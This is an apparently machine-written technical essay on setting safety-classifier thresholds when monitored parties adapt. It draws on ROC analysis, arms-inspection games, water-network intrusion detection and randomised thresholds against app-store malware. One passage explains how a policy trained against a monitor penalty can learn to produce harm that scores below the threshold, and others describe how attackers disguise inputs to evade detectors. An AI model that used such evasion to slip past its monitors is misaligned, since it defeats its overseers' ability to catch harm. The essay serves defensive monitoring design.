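# Setting safety-classifier thresholds when the monitored system or user adapts

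## Detection thresholds and what changes when the monitored party responds

A safety classifier is a program that scores cases, such as emails, loan applications, chatbot requests or actions by an AI system. A higher score means that the case looks more like known harm. The operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every case that scores above it. A person may then review the flagged case, or software may block it. If the case is the output of a model in training, the training process may reduce the model's reward.

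Operators usually fit the threshold on a fixed set of labeled past cases. Keeping that threshold static assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) lists several ways this assumption can fail, including slow drift in how people write, users who mix languages, and adversarial adaptation. The classifier itself causes adversarial adaptation, unlike the others. For example, spammers reword their emails because a filter blocks the old wording, so data from before the filter existed don't include the rewording.

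### Scores, error rates and the ROC curve

Two rates describe how a threshold performs. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags; the rest are misses. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so an operator who wants fewer misses must generally accept more false alarms. Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, gives an example with ten positive and ten negative scored cases (for a safety classifier, harmful and harmless). A threshold of 0.5 catches seven of the positives and wrongly flags three of the negatives. Raising it to 0.65 catches six positives and wrongly flags one negative.

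Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from signal detection theory. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the classifier flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything, and choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve.

Suppose that harmless scores are normally distributed with mean 0, harmful scores are normally distributed with mean 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The FPR at any threshold is the share of harmless scores above it, and the TPR is the share of harmful scores above it. Only 1% of harmless scores are above 2.33, so an operator who will tolerate a 1% FPR sets the threshold there. That threshold is 0.67 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so the classifier catches about 75% of harmful cases.

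### The cost-minimising threshold

Why 1%, though? The textbook answer starts from costs. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are harmful, let M be the cost of a miss, and let F be the cost of a false alarm. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write the expected cost per case as

expected cost = p × (1 − TPR) × M + (1 − p) × FPR × F

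Now lower the threshold by a hair. TPR rises a little, which saves p × M for each unit of the rise, and FPR rises a little, which costs (1 − p) × F for each unit. The operator should keep going while the saving exceeds the cost and stop where the two balance, which happens where

slope of the ROC curve = (1 − p) × F / (p × M)

We write K for the right-hand side. Flach shows that the slope of the ROC curve at a given score equals the density of harmful cases at that score divided by the density of harmless ones. So the rule is to flag a case when its score is more than K times as common among harmful cases as among harmless ones. For the two bell curves, the density ratio at score s is exp(3s − 4.5), so the threshold is 1.5 + ln(K)/3.

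Provost and Fawcett work out K for two situations in which harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by five to one. If both errors count equally, K is 5. If a miss counts 25 times as much as a false alarm, as it might in fraud detection, K is 1/5. For the bell curves, switching from the first weighting to the second lowers the best threshold from 2.04 to 0.96 and raises the FPR from about 2% to about 17%, with the same classifier and data.

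Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, uses probabilities to reach an equivalent rule: flag a case when the expected cost of flagging it is no greater than the expected cost of letting it through. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule is to flag a case when the probability of harm is at least F/(F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. This threshold can be far below one half. Elkan gives the example of a bank that may sensibly refuse a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate.

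A threshold chosen by counting errors without weighing their severity can miss every harmful case. Provost and Fawcett point out that when harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, a rule that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

Few operators can estimate M, so many use the Neyman-Pearson criterion instead, capping the FPR and accepting whatever TPR the cap allows. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, do this for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a language model past its safety training. They set the threshold at the 95th or 99th percentile of scores on harmless prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% cap, about ten score above the threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, stay closer to the cost formula and pick the threshold that minimises a weighted average of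 error rates on validation data.

A cap on the FPR still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the bell-curve example K at 2.33 is about 12, so if 1% of cases are harmful, the 1% cap is optimal only if a miss is about 8.3 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same cap implies a ratio of about 84. Operators often base the cap on how many flags their reviewers can handle, which is sensible. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. An FPR of 1% sends the analysts about 500 legitimate emails a day, and an FPR of 1.5% sends them about 750.

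### What a shift in scores does

Provost and Fawcett warn that cost analyses of this kind assume "that the distributions are precisely known and static". Some departures from that assumption matter little. If the base rate or the costs change, K changes and the operator moves to another point on the same ROC curve. Provost and Fawcett propose a hybrid classifier that keeps every potentially optimal point available so that the operator can make this move after deployment. Elkan gives a formula that corrects a classifier's probabilities for a new base rate, provided that the mix of cases within the harmful group and within the harmless group stays the same. Adaptation changes the mix within these groups, so the formula no longer applies.

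In the bell-curve example, if attackers find a way to lower their scores by 1, harmful scores centre on 2 instead of 3. With the threshold still at 2.33, the FPR stays at 1% because harmless scores have not changed, but the TPR falls from about 75% to about 37%. To restore the TPR to 75%, the operator must also lower the threshold by 1, to 1.33, which raises the FPR to about 9%. The table below shows the results for 10,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. Its last column gives the total loss, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 8.3.

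| Situation | Threshold | Harm caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 2.33 | 75 | 99 | 307 |
| Scores drop by 1, threshold stays | 2.33 | 37 | 99 | 620 |
| Operator restores the 75% TPR | 1.33 | 75 | 915 | 1,123 |
| Operator minimises cost afresh | 2.24 | 41 | 124 | 618 |

The last two rows are worth a second look. An operator who insists on the old catch rate nearly doubles the total cost, and one who redoes the optimisation with perfect knowledge of the new distribution moves the threshold by less than 0.1 and saves next to nothing. The threshold was never badly placed for the new situation. The loss came from the ROC curve itself, which the attackers pushed down, and no choice of point on the lower curve recovers the old performance. (With other costs the refitted threshold would move further, but it would still sit on the lower curve.)

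The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of a classifier's quality, shows little of this change. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and in the example it falls from 0.98 to 0.92 while the catch rate halves. Tehabsim and colleagues object to the measure on similar grounds, because they found detectors with a high area that miss most attacks of a particular kind when the FPR must be low.

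Thresholds can also fail when nobody adapts. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector's FPR on those prompts was between about 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. The real users wrote differently from the people who had composed the curated set, but not in response to the detector. Setting the threshold on real-user prompts improved control of the FPR.

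Statistical guarantees mostly address this milder problem. Bista and colleagues use conformal calibration, which ranks each new score against the scores of known harmless cases and flags it only if it would fall in, say, the top 1%. This keeps the FPR at or below 1% provided that future harmless cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means that nobody could tell the two sets apart. If the harmless distribution drifts by a total variation distance of ε (the most that the probability of any event differs between the two distributions), the bound rises to 1% plus ε. Bista and colleagues say they guarantee nothing about recall. Attackers who lower only their own scores don't change the harmless distribution, so the guarantee would hold throughout the example even as half the detections disappeared.

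The operator may not notice, either, because the number of flags in the table falls from 174 to 136, as it could if harm had declined. Leong stresses that a decline in accuracy produces no error signal until someone provides the true labels, and that periodic checks may find the problem only after days or weeks.

### Attackers, populations and policies

The drop of 1 in the example was an assumption. How far scores really move, and whose, depends on who is adapting.

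An attacker looks for inputs that the classifier fails to flag. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model an attacker who weighs the reward from an attack against the penalty for being detected. They criticise earlier work for neglecting the tension between evading a classifier and keeping an attack effective. For example, a spammer can reword an email to evade a filter, but removing the sales pitch would defeat the email's purpose. Attackers also differ in how much they can observe. Someone with a copy of the classifier can see the score of every attempt, while someone using a service from outside may learn only whether it refused, and perhaps not even that if the operator logs flags silently. An attacker can work quickly, since a failed attempt often has little consequence and the next can follow within minutes, and may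 need to succeed only once.

A population can learn a rule without anyone intending harm, and most people learn it without experimenting, by hearing what worked for a neighbour or reading the criteria. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) mentions loan applicants who sign up for many credit cards to raise their credit scores, and connects such behaviour to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Individuals see the decision in their own case and whatever the institution publishes, and this knowledge usually takes far longer to spread than an attacker takes to try again. The scores of harmless cases change too. If everyone in the bell-curve example lowered their score by exactly 1, a threshold of 1.33 would restore both the 1% FPR and the 75% TPR, and the operator would have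 lost only the time it took to find out. Lasting damage comes from uneven learning, when some people know the rule or are able to act on it and others are not.

The monitored party can also be a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs. Training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. If developers subtract reward whenever a monitor flags an output, each training update makes flagged outputs a little less likely. The policy need not contain any representation of the monitor, because training passes on only the reward. The policy can earn more reward either by no longer producing the harmful output or by producing harm in a form that scores below the threshold. The penalty alone does not distinguish between these changes, and correlated errors, meaning mistakes by the monitor that follow a pattern, make the evasive change easier for training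 to reach. The policy shifts at every update, and a training run samples a great many outputs, typically against a monitor that stays fixed unless the developers retrain it.

### Who moves first and who moves last

In game theory, a party's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the other party does. Against a threshold of 2.33, an attacker's best response might be to disguise an attack just enough to score 2.3, since more disguise would make the attack less effective.

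A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. It suits situations in which the two sides move at the same time, or in which neither can see the other's choice before making its own. In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees that commitment before choosing its own strategy. The leader chooses the commitment that gives it the best outcome once the follower has responded.

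The order of moves can matter a lot. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example in which a defender chooses a row and an attacker chooses a column. Each cell lists the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row a gives the defender a higher payoff than row b whatever the attacker does. If both move at once, the defender therefore plays a and the attacker plays c, which is the only Nash equilibrium and gives each of them 1. If the defender instead commits visibly in advance to tossing a fair coin between a and b, the attacker expects 0.5 from either column. If the tie breaks in the defender's favour, the attacker plays d and the defender gets 2.5 on average. The defender can remove the tie by playing b slightly more than half the time, which makes d strictly better for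 the attacker and barely lowers the defender's average payoff. Committing to play b some of the time helps the defender, even though b is always worse than a, because the commitment changes what the attacker does.

Under the same tie-breaking rule, a leader never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, since it could always commit to its Nash strategy. But the advantage depends on the follower seeing the commitment, and Korzhyk and colleagues note that attackers may act without first watching the defender, especially where defences are hard to observe, as with undercover officers. The leader also needs a fair idea of what the follower wants, while the follower can respond to what it sees without knowing the leader's aims.

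In practice, the order of moves isn't fixed in advance. Zrnic and colleagues argue that it depends on how quickly each side adapts. The slower party leads, because the faster one can settle into its best response before the slower one moves again. If a spam filter stays in place for many months, spammers have time to work out which emails best get past it, so the filter's operator leads. If the operator retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, and they must choose emails that will still do well after the filter has adapted to them. Leading is not always the better position. For logistic regression, a standard model, Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides prefer that the people being classified lead.

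That result somewhat overstates the fast operator's advantage. Retraining every few hours helps only if the operator learns every few hours which cases were harmful, and as Leong observes, labels in production usually come late. They are likely to be scarcest for the harmful cases the classifier missed, because nothing flagged those for review. An operator with ample computing power can therefore still adapt more slowly than the party it monitors.

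An operator who fits a threshold on old data and leaves it in place has become the leader of a Stackelberg game, probably without meaning to, and has evaluated that threshold only against people who had not yet responded to it. Refitting on newer data does not necessarily solve the problem, since each new threshold can provoke a new response. The study of such loops is called performative prediction. It remains an open question, as much empirical as theoretical, how far a threshold's FPR and TPR move from their values on static data once attackers, ordinary people or models in training have made their best response, and whether an operator who anticipates that response can choose a better threshold.

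## Arms inspections and a water network: announcing the threshold first

Some of the earliest mathematics on monitored parties that respond to the monitor came from arms control. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) traces the first serious attempts to the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspections. In an inspection game, an inspector checks whether an inspectee is keeping to certain rules that the inspectee could gain by breaking. The standard example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities to deter states from diverting material to weapons. Tax audits and ticket checks on trains have the same structure.

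*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. The inspector measures something, such as the amount of nuclear material that seems to be missing from a plant's accounts, and raises an alarm if the measurement passes a threshold. Measurements contain errors, so the test has an FPR and a TPR like any other classifier. The inspectee decides the base rate of violations with the test in mind, whereas in an ordinary statistical problem the base rate is a fact for the inspector to estimate. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection games from quality control on this basis, since quality control involves no strategic adversary.

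### How much detection deters

Take the simplest version in Avenhaus's paper, scaled so that an undetected violation gains the inspectee 1. Complying is worth 0, and a detected violation costs b. An inspectee who violates can then expect

(1 − TPR) × 1 − TPR × b

The expected payoff from violating is no better than the 0 from complying once the TPR reaches 1/(1 + b). If the violator's loss from being caught is four times the gain from succeeding (b = 4), catching 20% of violations is enough. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain (b = 0.25), the inspector must catch 80%.

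We can use the bell curves from the previous section, with harmless scores centred on 0 and harmful scores on 3, to calculate the thresholds that meet these requirements and the false alarms that result.

| Cost of detection (b) | TPR needed | Threshold | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 3.84 | 0.006% |
| 1 | 50% | 3.00 | 0.13% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 2.16 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 1.33 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.67 | 25% |

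With the same classifier, deterring at b = 0.25 takes about 250 times as many false alarms as deterring at b = 4. A state that would face sanctions may belong near the top of the table, while someone who can replace a lost online account the same day belongs near the bottom, where deterrence is hardly practical.

In this calculation, the inspectee's payoffs determine the threshold. The base rate and the cost of a miss don't appear, although the cost-minimising rule needed both. The inspector's own costs matter only for deciding whether deterrence is worth the false alarms it requires.

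False alarms usually hurt the inspectee too, and that weakens deterrence, because an honest party that faces accusations anyway has less reason to stay honest. If a false alarm costs the inspectee f, complying is worth −f × FPR instead of 0, and the condition becomes

TPR ≥ (1 + f × FPR) / (1 + b)

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds the best FPR by writing the same condition as an equation and solving it. The size of the correction depends on the classifier. With b = 0.25 and f = 0.2, the FPR needed in the bell-curve example rises only from 1.54% to 1.58%. For a much weaker classifier, whose harmful scores centre on 1 instead of 3, the FPR needed rises from 44% to 60%.

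### Why the inspector should go first

A test that would deter violations is of little use if the inspectee doubts the inspector will run it. Suppose the two sides choose at the same time, and the inspector either runs a fixed test or doesn't test. If the inspectee were certain to comply, the test could only produce false alarms, so the inspector would do better not to test. But then the inspectee would do better to violate, and the inspector would want to test. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random.

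Suppose b is 4 and the test has a 1% FPR and a 75% TPR. The inspector loses 1 from a false alarm, 2 from a violation it catches and 10 from a violation it misses. A caught violation is still a loss because the treaty has failed to prevent it. In equilibrium the inspector tests about 27% of the time, so its chance of catching a violation is 20%, which leaves the inspectee indifferent between violating and complying. The inspectee violates about 0.17% of the time. That is low, but Avenhaus's payoffs exclude the cost of inspecting. If sending a team costs another 1, the violation rate rises to about 17%.

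Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, compare simultaneous and sequential versions of an arms-inspection game. In the simultaneous game, none of the three possible equilibria guarantees compliance. In the sequential game, an inspector who credibly announces an inspection strategy in advance can deter violation with certainty if detection is likely enough.

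The announced strategy need not be tougher than the equilibrium one. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), von Stengel describes the commitment as a roulette wheel that decides, with a probability the inspectee can verify, whether an inspection takes place. In the example above, the inspector would commit to testing 27% of the time, or slightly more to break the tie. The inspectee then complies, and the inspector's average loss falls to about a sixth of what it was. The inspectee's expected payoff remains 0.

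Von Stengel mainly studies a game over many periods with a limited number of inspections, where commitment can have a large effect. Consider one inspection, two periods and an inspectee who wants to violate once. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period. A detected violation gives the inspectee a payoff of -4 and the inspector -0.5, while a missed violation gives the inspectee 1 and the inspector -1. Under von Stengel's formulas, the inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability 1/6. In simultaneous play, the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the chance of a violation at some point is about 72%. If the inspector commits to the same 1/6, the inspectee complies in the first period and violates in the second only if it has seen the inspector use the inspection. The chance of a violation falls to 17%, and the inspector's expected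 loss falls from 0.67 to 0.17.

Avenhaus has the inspector commit to a false-alarm rate instead, and run the test every time. As the inspector raises the announced FPR from zero, violating remains worthwhile until the TPR reaches the deterrence level. The inspector's loss drops sharply there, then rises slowly as false alarms increase. With the values above and no loss from the inspection itself, the inspector loses about 8.4 on average with a threshold slightly above 3.84, and almost nothing with one slightly below it. An inspector who is unsure of b should therefore choose a lower threshold. A threshold of 3 has an FPR of only 0.13%, and it deters everyone who would lose at least as much from detection as they would gain from success.

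Running a lenient test every time also beats running a strict test some of the time, at least when the test takes few resources to run. Both can give an overall detection rate of 20%, but the strict test, run on 27% of occasions, has an overall false-positive rate of 0.27%, compared with 0.006% for the lenient one. Testing every time suits software, which can score every case with little effort, better than teams of inspectors who have to travel.

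Committing to an inspection rate does not always benefit the inspector. Von Stengel's result requires that the inspector prefer compliance to violation when it tests at the equilibrium rate. That condition fails in Avenhaus's model of ticket checks in Munich, where the transport company keeps the fines. Suppose that a fare is 3 euros, a fine is 60 and a check costs 1.50. In equilibrium the company checks 5% of passengers (fare divided by fine), and 2.5% dodge the fare (cost of a check divided by fine). The company nets about 2.93 euros per passenger. If it committed to the same 5% and everybody paid, it would still net about 2.93 euros, because the lost fines would cancel out the extra fares. A company that cares only about money therefore gains nothing by announcing the rate.

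According to Avenhaus, arms control officials also often complain that game theorists assume a state might cheat even though it has ratified the treaty. Avenhaus replies that showing that compliance is an equilibrium requires working out what a state would gain by cheating.

The harder problem is keeping the commitment. Von Stengel notes that the inspector needs the power to commit because it would otherwise prefer not to inspect an inspectee who complies. An operator who refits a classifier on recent data can break the commitment without noticing. After a year of successful deterrence, the labelled cases contain almost no violations, so the estimated base rate is close to zero. The cost-minimising rule then gives an extremely high threshold, because it is calculated as if the low base rate were fixed, when deterrence is keeping it low. If the operator adopts that threshold, the deterrent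 disappears and violations become worthwhile again.

### A detector for a water network

The model so far covers only whether the inspector catches a violation, but the speed of detection also matters. Avenhaus and Krieger quote the aim of nuclear safeguards as deterrence "by the risk of early detection". Avenhaus and Okada show that when losses depend on time, the inspector can judge a test by its average run lengths, which are the average times until an alarm when the inspectee complies and when it violates.

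*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) applies a similar trade-off to a case without deterrence. The attacker will strike whatever the threshold is and chooses only the time. In the paper's example, attackers take over the pressure sensors in a water-distribution network and feed the operator false readings. The damage depends on the hour, because a disruption matters more when demand for water is high.

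A typical detector for this purpose keeps a running total of how far each reading departs from what the operator expects. The total can't fall below zero, and the detector raises an alarm when it passes the threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay before the detector notices a real attack. The defender's loss over T time steps is

loss = C × FPR × T + damage from the start of the attack until detection

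where C is the cost of investigating a false alarm. The defender sets the threshold first. The attacker knows it, starts at the time that will do the most damage and never stops before detection.

A small example shows why the attacker's choice matters. Suppose the damage in six successive steps is 1, 1, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and each false alarm counts as a loss of 10. One setting detects attacks without delay and has a false-positive rate of 10% per step, so its expected loss from false alarms is 10 × 0.10 × 6 = 6. The other detects attacks one step late and has a rate of 3% per step, so its expected loss from false alarms is 1.8.

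| Setting | False alarms | Damage, random start | Total | Damage, chosen start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6.0 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 5 | 11.0 |
| One step late | 1.8 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 10 | 11.8 |

If attacks start at random, the slower setting leads to clearly lower losses. An attacker who picks the time starts at step 3 and is active during both high-loss steps before the slower setting detects anything, so the faster setting is better. An operator who estimated damage from randomly timed test attacks would choose the wrong threshold here, even with a perfect estimate of the ROC curve.

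The algorithm finds the best fixed threshold by exhaustive search, as in the table. For each possible delay, it tries every start time and keeps the one that leads to the most damage. It then adds the loss from false alarms at that delay, and picks the delay with the lowest total. Reusing sums from one start time to the next keeps the work at most proportional to T².

Ghafouri and colleagues also let the threshold vary over time, with a penalty for each change. Their method caps the damage that any attack may do, finds the schedule of thresholds with the smallest loss under that cap, and repeats this for every cap that could matter. In the six-step example, the lowest possible cap is 5, which requires the fast setting in steps 2, 3 and 4 and gives a total loss of 8.9 before any penalty for changes. A cap of 6 requires the fast setting only in step 3 and lowers that total to 8.5. The attacker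 then does equally well by starting at step 2 or step 4, and has no advantage in starting at step 3, previously the obvious choice. This schedule changes the threshold twice, which is worthwhile if the penalty per change is below 1.10. Between 1.10 and 1.40, the defender should make only one change, keeping the fast setting through step 4 and using the slower one afterwards, for a total of 9.6 plus the penalty. Above 1.40, the defender should keep the fast setting throughout, for a total of 11.

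The full simulation covers 24 hours, with damage proportional to a published curve of hourly water demand. At C = 7, the best fixed threshold detects attacks after 5 hours. The attacker starts at hour 10 and does 91 units of damage, and the defender's total loss is 171.30. At C = 8, the defender accepts a delay of 6 hours. The attacker then starts at hour 9 and does 99 units of damage, and the defender's total loss rises to 181.86.

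With C still at 8 and each threshold change adding 10 to the loss, the best time-varying schedule is very lenient for the first 11 hours, very sensitive from hour 12 to hour 15 and a little less sensitive afterwards. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the worst attack against this schedule does 39 units of damage and that the total loss falls to 138.88, 24% less than with the fixed threshold. The reduction comes entirely from less damage, although they motivate the schedule by the false alarms it avoids in quiet hours. False alarms and threshold changes together add about 100 to the loss, compared with 83 from false alarms alone under the fixed threshold. If each change adds 45 or more, the best schedule is a fixed threshold.

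The figure of 39 looks too low, though. Under this schedule, the paper's detection rule would let an attack that starts in hour 1 run until hour 12. With a fixed threshold, the damage in hours 9 to 15 totals 99. If hours 13 and 14 account for 39 of that, the other five hours account for 60, and the early attack covers four of them. That attack would do more than 39 units of damage unless damage was unusually high in hour 15 and almost zero overnight, so the real saving may be smaller than 24%.

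### Rare attacks and disguised ones

Ghafouri and colleagues need to know less about their adversary than the arms inspector does. If the attacker wants something other than maximum damage, the defender loses less than the model predicts, so the worst case is a safe assumption. However, they count the loss from one full attack in every period. In the six-step example, the faster setting is better against a strategic attacker only if an attack is at least 84% likely. If attacks come on one day in a hundred, the slower setting is much better.

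This assumption probably also explains the strangely high number of false alarms in the simulation. At C = 7, false alarms account for about 80 of the total loss of 171, which works out to between 11 and 12 false alarms a day. A defender who expects an attack every day may find that worthwhile, but few real operators expect attacks that often.

Both models also assume that the ROC curve is known. An operator can measure the FPR on ordinary days, but the TPR and the delay depend on what an attack looks like, which the attacker partly controls. Ghafouri and colleagues take the trade-off between delay and false alarms from earlier published results and let the attacker choose only the start time. They justify this by arguing that attackers can hide how they broke into a system but not the abnormal data they must send to do harm. However, they also cite a proof that an attack is undetectable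 if its measurements match those of some normal operating condition.

In Avenhaus and Okada's model, the inspectee wants to divert a fixed total of nuclear material and can disguise the diversion by spreading it over several stages. For each overall FPR, the inspector looks for the test with the lowest miss rate when the inspectee spreads the diversion in the way that test is least likely to detect. The deterrence condition uses that worst-case miss rate, so the threshold already allows for the inspectee's best response. This works because the inspector can describe every possible diversion in advance and knows how each would affect the measurements.

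If the inspectee finds a disguise that the inspector left out, deterrence can fail all at once. Suppose b is 4, the inspector has announced a threshold of 3.84, and a new disguise lowers harmful scores by 1. The test now catches 3% of violations instead of 20%, and a violation is worth about 0.84 on average to the inspectee. In the previous section, the same drop in scores halved the number of detections among a fixed group of attackers. Here it also gives everyone whom the test used to deter a reason to violate. The disguise may make a violation less useful, but even if it halves the gain, the inspector would have to catch 11% of violations to deter them. If the disguise doesn't reduce the gain, the inspector has to lower the threshold to 2.84 to restore deterrence, which raises the FPR from 0.006% to 0.22%. At b = 0.25, the FPR would go from 1.5% to 12%.

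An exact announcement is also less attractive against an inspectee who can adjust the score. Someone who can only decide whether to violate learns from it that violation doesn't pay, while someone who can disguise a violation learns how much disguise is enough. (Thresholds drawn at random are one possible answer, which Ghafouri and colleagues leave to future work.)

The defender's problem is much harder to solve when the attacker can choose the form of the attack. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) studies attackers who tamper with traffic signals to cause congestion. The defender first sets the false-positive rate of the detector at each intersection. The attacker then chooses which signals to compromise and how to change their timing, and after detection the defender adjusts the remaining signals to limit the damage. The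 detection delay depends on the attack as well as the threshold, so an attacker may accept less congestion per hour to gain more hours before detection. The defender can therefore no longer find the best response by checking a list of start times. Laszka and colleagues show that finding optimal strategies in this game is computationally hard, so they use heuristic searches instead.

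## Malware in an app store: drawing the threshold at random

An operator who picks the threshold at random can announce the probability of each threshold without telling attackers how much disguise will be enough to evade detection. Dritsoula and colleagues work out the best probabilities to use, and malicious apps in an online store are one of their main examples.

In their game, a developer is an attacker with probability p and harmless otherwise. The store sees a list v of an app's features, such as the permissions it asks for. An attacker who publishes an app with features v earns a reward R(v) and keeps it even if the store catches the app, because by then the app has already collected ad money or personal data. Getting caught costs the attacker c_d, the future income lost to a ban. So

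attacker's payoff = R(v) − c_d × (probability that the store flags v)

The store loses whatever the attacker gains, and pays c_fa for each harmless app it flags. (It counts c_d as a gain, since honest apps take over the banned app's ad space.) Per attacker,

store's loss = attacker's payoff + c_fa × FPR × (1 − p)/p

where the last fraction is the number of harmless developers for each attacker.

Dritsoula and colleagues admit that these payoffs don't suit every problem. A filter that blocks spam before anyone reads it leaves the spammer with no reward. Tax fines usually grow with the amount hidden, whereas the penalty c_d is the same for every attack.

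### Why a fixed threshold does not last

Suppose there are three kinds of app, which earn an attacker 1, 2 or 3. Among harmless apps, 70% look like the low-reward kind, 20% like the medium and 10% like the high. One developer in five is an attacker, c_d is 4 and c_fa is 1.2. There are then four harmless developers for each attacker, and the store would lose 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 by flagging all four.

If the store flags only high-reward apps, attackers switch to medium ones and earn 2. The store then does better by lowering its threshold to flag medium apps too, but attackers switch to low-reward apps and the store catches none of them. Flagging every app would gain the store 4 per attacker but lose it 4.8 through false alarms, so its best reply is to flag nothing, and attackers go back to high-reward apps.

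A fixed threshold can be an equilibrium if attackers lose little by getting caught. With c_d at 0.5, they would publish high-reward apps, accept the ban and still earn 2.5, more than they could from a medium-reward app. The store would keep flagging high-reward apps, and neither side would want to change. But Dritsoula and colleagues find that only random strategies are stable in most cases of interest.

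### Finding the odds

With 20 possible combinations of features, a store could choose at random among more than a million classifiers, each flagging a different set of combinations. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the store does just as well by choosing only among thresholds on the attacker's reward, of which there are at most 21.

The proof first shows that the mix affects payoffs only through the probability of detection it gives each app, and then that in equilibrium this probability never falls as the reward rises, provided that harmless developers sometimes publish every kind of app. The store has no reason to flag apps that attackers never use, since that would produce only false alarms. Attackers will use two kinds of app only if both give the same average payoff, so the one with the larger reward must also be more likely to be detected. Finally, a random threshold can produce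 any set of detection probabilities that never fall as the reward rises.

The store applies this threshold to how much an attacker would gain from an app like this one, whereas the thresholds in the earlier sections applied to how strongly a case resembled known harm.

To make attackers indifferent between low, medium and high-reward apps, each extra unit of reward must raise the probability of detection by 1/c_d, or 0.25. Low-reward apps therefore get a probability of 0, medium ones 0.25 and high ones 0.5. The store can do this by flagging both medium and high-reward apps a quarter of the time, only high-reward apps another quarter, and nothing the other half. An attacker then expects 1 from a low-reward app, 2 − 4 × 0.25 = 1 from a medium one and 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1 from a high one.

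| Store's rule | Attacker's best app | Attacker's payoff | FPR | Store's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | High | 3 | 0% | 3.00 |
| Flag high | Medium | 2 | 10% | 2.48 |
| Flag medium and high | Low | 1 | 30% | 2.44 |
| Random threshold | Any | 1 | 10% | 1.48 |

The random rule has a false positive rate of 10% (0.25 × 20% + 0.5 × 10%), the same as flagging only high-reward apps, but it halves the attacker's payoff. It gives the attacker the same payoff as the strictest rule in the table, with a third of the false alarms.

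The store must also be indifferent between the thresholds it draws from, or it would stop choosing at random. Flagging medium-reward apps loses it 4.8 × 0.2 = 0.96 per attacker in false alarms and gains it 4 times the share of attackers who publish them. These are equal when that share is 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.12 for high-reward apps, and the remaining 0.64 of attackers publish low-reward ones. The store doesn't flag low-reward apps, because doing so would gain it 2.56 and lose it 3.36.

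Attackers in this equilibrium imitate harmless developers by using medium apps twice as often as high-reward ones. They use each type 1.2 times as often as harmless developers do. If more of them published high-reward apps, the store would flag every such app and drive them away. The ratio of 1.2 equals K from the cost-minimising rule, the ratio at which flagging and not flagging cost the same.

Past data can therefore make a fixed threshold look better than it is. If the store used labelled apps collected during this equilibrium to compare the three fixed rules in the table, each would appear to cost 1.48 per attacker, the same as the lottery. Once attackers responded to the chosen rule, it would cost between 2.44 and 3.00.

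Real attackers may not randomise so precisely. Dritsoula and colleagues reply that the defender's equilibrium strategy also minimises the defender's worst-case loss. In the example, the store loses 1.48 whichever app the attacker publishes.

In a larger example, an attacker can access a target up to 100 times, gaining 1 each time and losing 120 if detected. Normal users access it 20 times on average. Under the paper's formulas, attackers make at least 23 accesses, and the probability of detection rises by 1/120 with each access beyond that. Someone who made all 100 accesses would have only about a 64% chance of being detected, although normal users practically never make that many. This is more an oddity of the equilibrium than useful advice, because a defender who always flagged such extreme behaviour would add almost no false alarms and give attackers no new opportunity.

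### Random points on a ROC curve

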